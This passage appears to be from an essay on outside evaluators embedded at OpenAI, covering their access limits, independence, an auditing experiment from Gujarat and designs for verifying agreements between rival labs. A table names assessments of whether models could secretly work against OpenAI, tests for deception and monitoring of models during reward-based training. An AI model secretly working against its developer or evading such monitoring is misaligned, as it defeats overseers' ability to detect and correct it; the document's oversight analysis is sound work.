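Evaluators' access to staff came into dispute in October, when OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak to evaluators, which would limit what evaluators can learn from them.

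### What OpenAI's assessors can see

On November 16, OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table shows what each is to examine and the main known limits.

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves the staff they talk to |
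| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no published results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward, and the monitoring of models | A narrower assessment than METR had proposed |
| Goodfire | The internal activity of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

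Outside assessors can get materials, including code, that the companies don't share with each other. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a passage in which OpenAI lists source code, training data and model checkpoints among the materials an assessor may get if its work requires them.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one contract in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI supplies the computing power, the devices and a place to work. OpenAI approves the staff who work there and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce may publish which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove secrets from the report, but an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full version and hears disputes. Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's.

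Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. Apollo may reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers could then treat the refusal as evidence, though it would be fairly weak if OpenAI often refuses for reasons of confidentiality.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. This restriction matters even more for a pacing agreement than for a safety test, because an evaluator who reads ordinary office conversation might notice an undeclared project, while one who sees only approved files and people probably won't.

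OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's six weeks were due to start in early December, so its report is unlikely to appear before 2027.

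### Should a rival believe the verdict?

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer has broken an agreement, and that an honest evaluator would detect a breach 80% of the time. If the rival is sure the evaluator is honest, a clean report lowers the rival's estimate to about 2%. If the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the evaluator would hide a breach, the same report lowers the estimate only to about 6%. This reduction is less than half as large, even if the evaluator is in fact honest.

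An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this worry is justified. Factories there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and three colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors hired by the factories routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

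AI companies still use something close to the old system, in which they choose their evaluators and can end the evaluators' access. Evaluators who take no fee avoid one source of pressure but still depend on the company for access, as the investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows. OpenAI invited researchers from METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, for two days, later extended to six days over three visits. The researchers got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redacted secrets, OpenAI's requests had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they told Reuters that they didn't want to deter developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this affected how they wrote and redacted the report.

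Even a fully independent evaluator can miss a breach for lack of time or skill. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that the same researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

There is some evidence that evaluators will publish uncomfortable findings. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was using AI to develop its models significantly faster. NPR says the report raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself. The report is imperfect evidence of METR's independence, because investors might take the same finding as good news. It also gave Anthropic's rivals some information about the company's pace, which could make them hurry.

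Partners could copy much of the Gujarat design. Every company in the agreement would pay into a common fund, and a lottery would assign evaluators from an approved list. A second team would repeat part of each evaluation. Each company could object to particular evaluators for security reasons, as states can with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. If a state's repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the agency's head refers the matter to its governing board. AI partners would need a similar body, because a developer with an unlimited veto could reject every competent evaluator.

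A rival would have more reason to trust an evaluator it had helped to choose, especially one that also worked inside its own company. METR now has arrangements with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could in principle hold them to the same standard. If the companies ban individual evaluators from working at both, METR could use separate teams, but the teams would have to compare results without exchanging secrets.

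The evaluators would also have to check whether a developer is keeping a promise to another company, which none of the announced assessments covers. They now judge whether models and safeguards are safe. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the evaluator tries to confirm or refute specific claims by the developer and publishes the result. That format could suit an agreement between rivals. The developer might claim that no training run since a certain date had exceeded the agreed limit, and the evaluator would look for one that had. To do so, it would need the developer's computing records, permission to talk to any employee, and a list of the developer's chips from an outside source.
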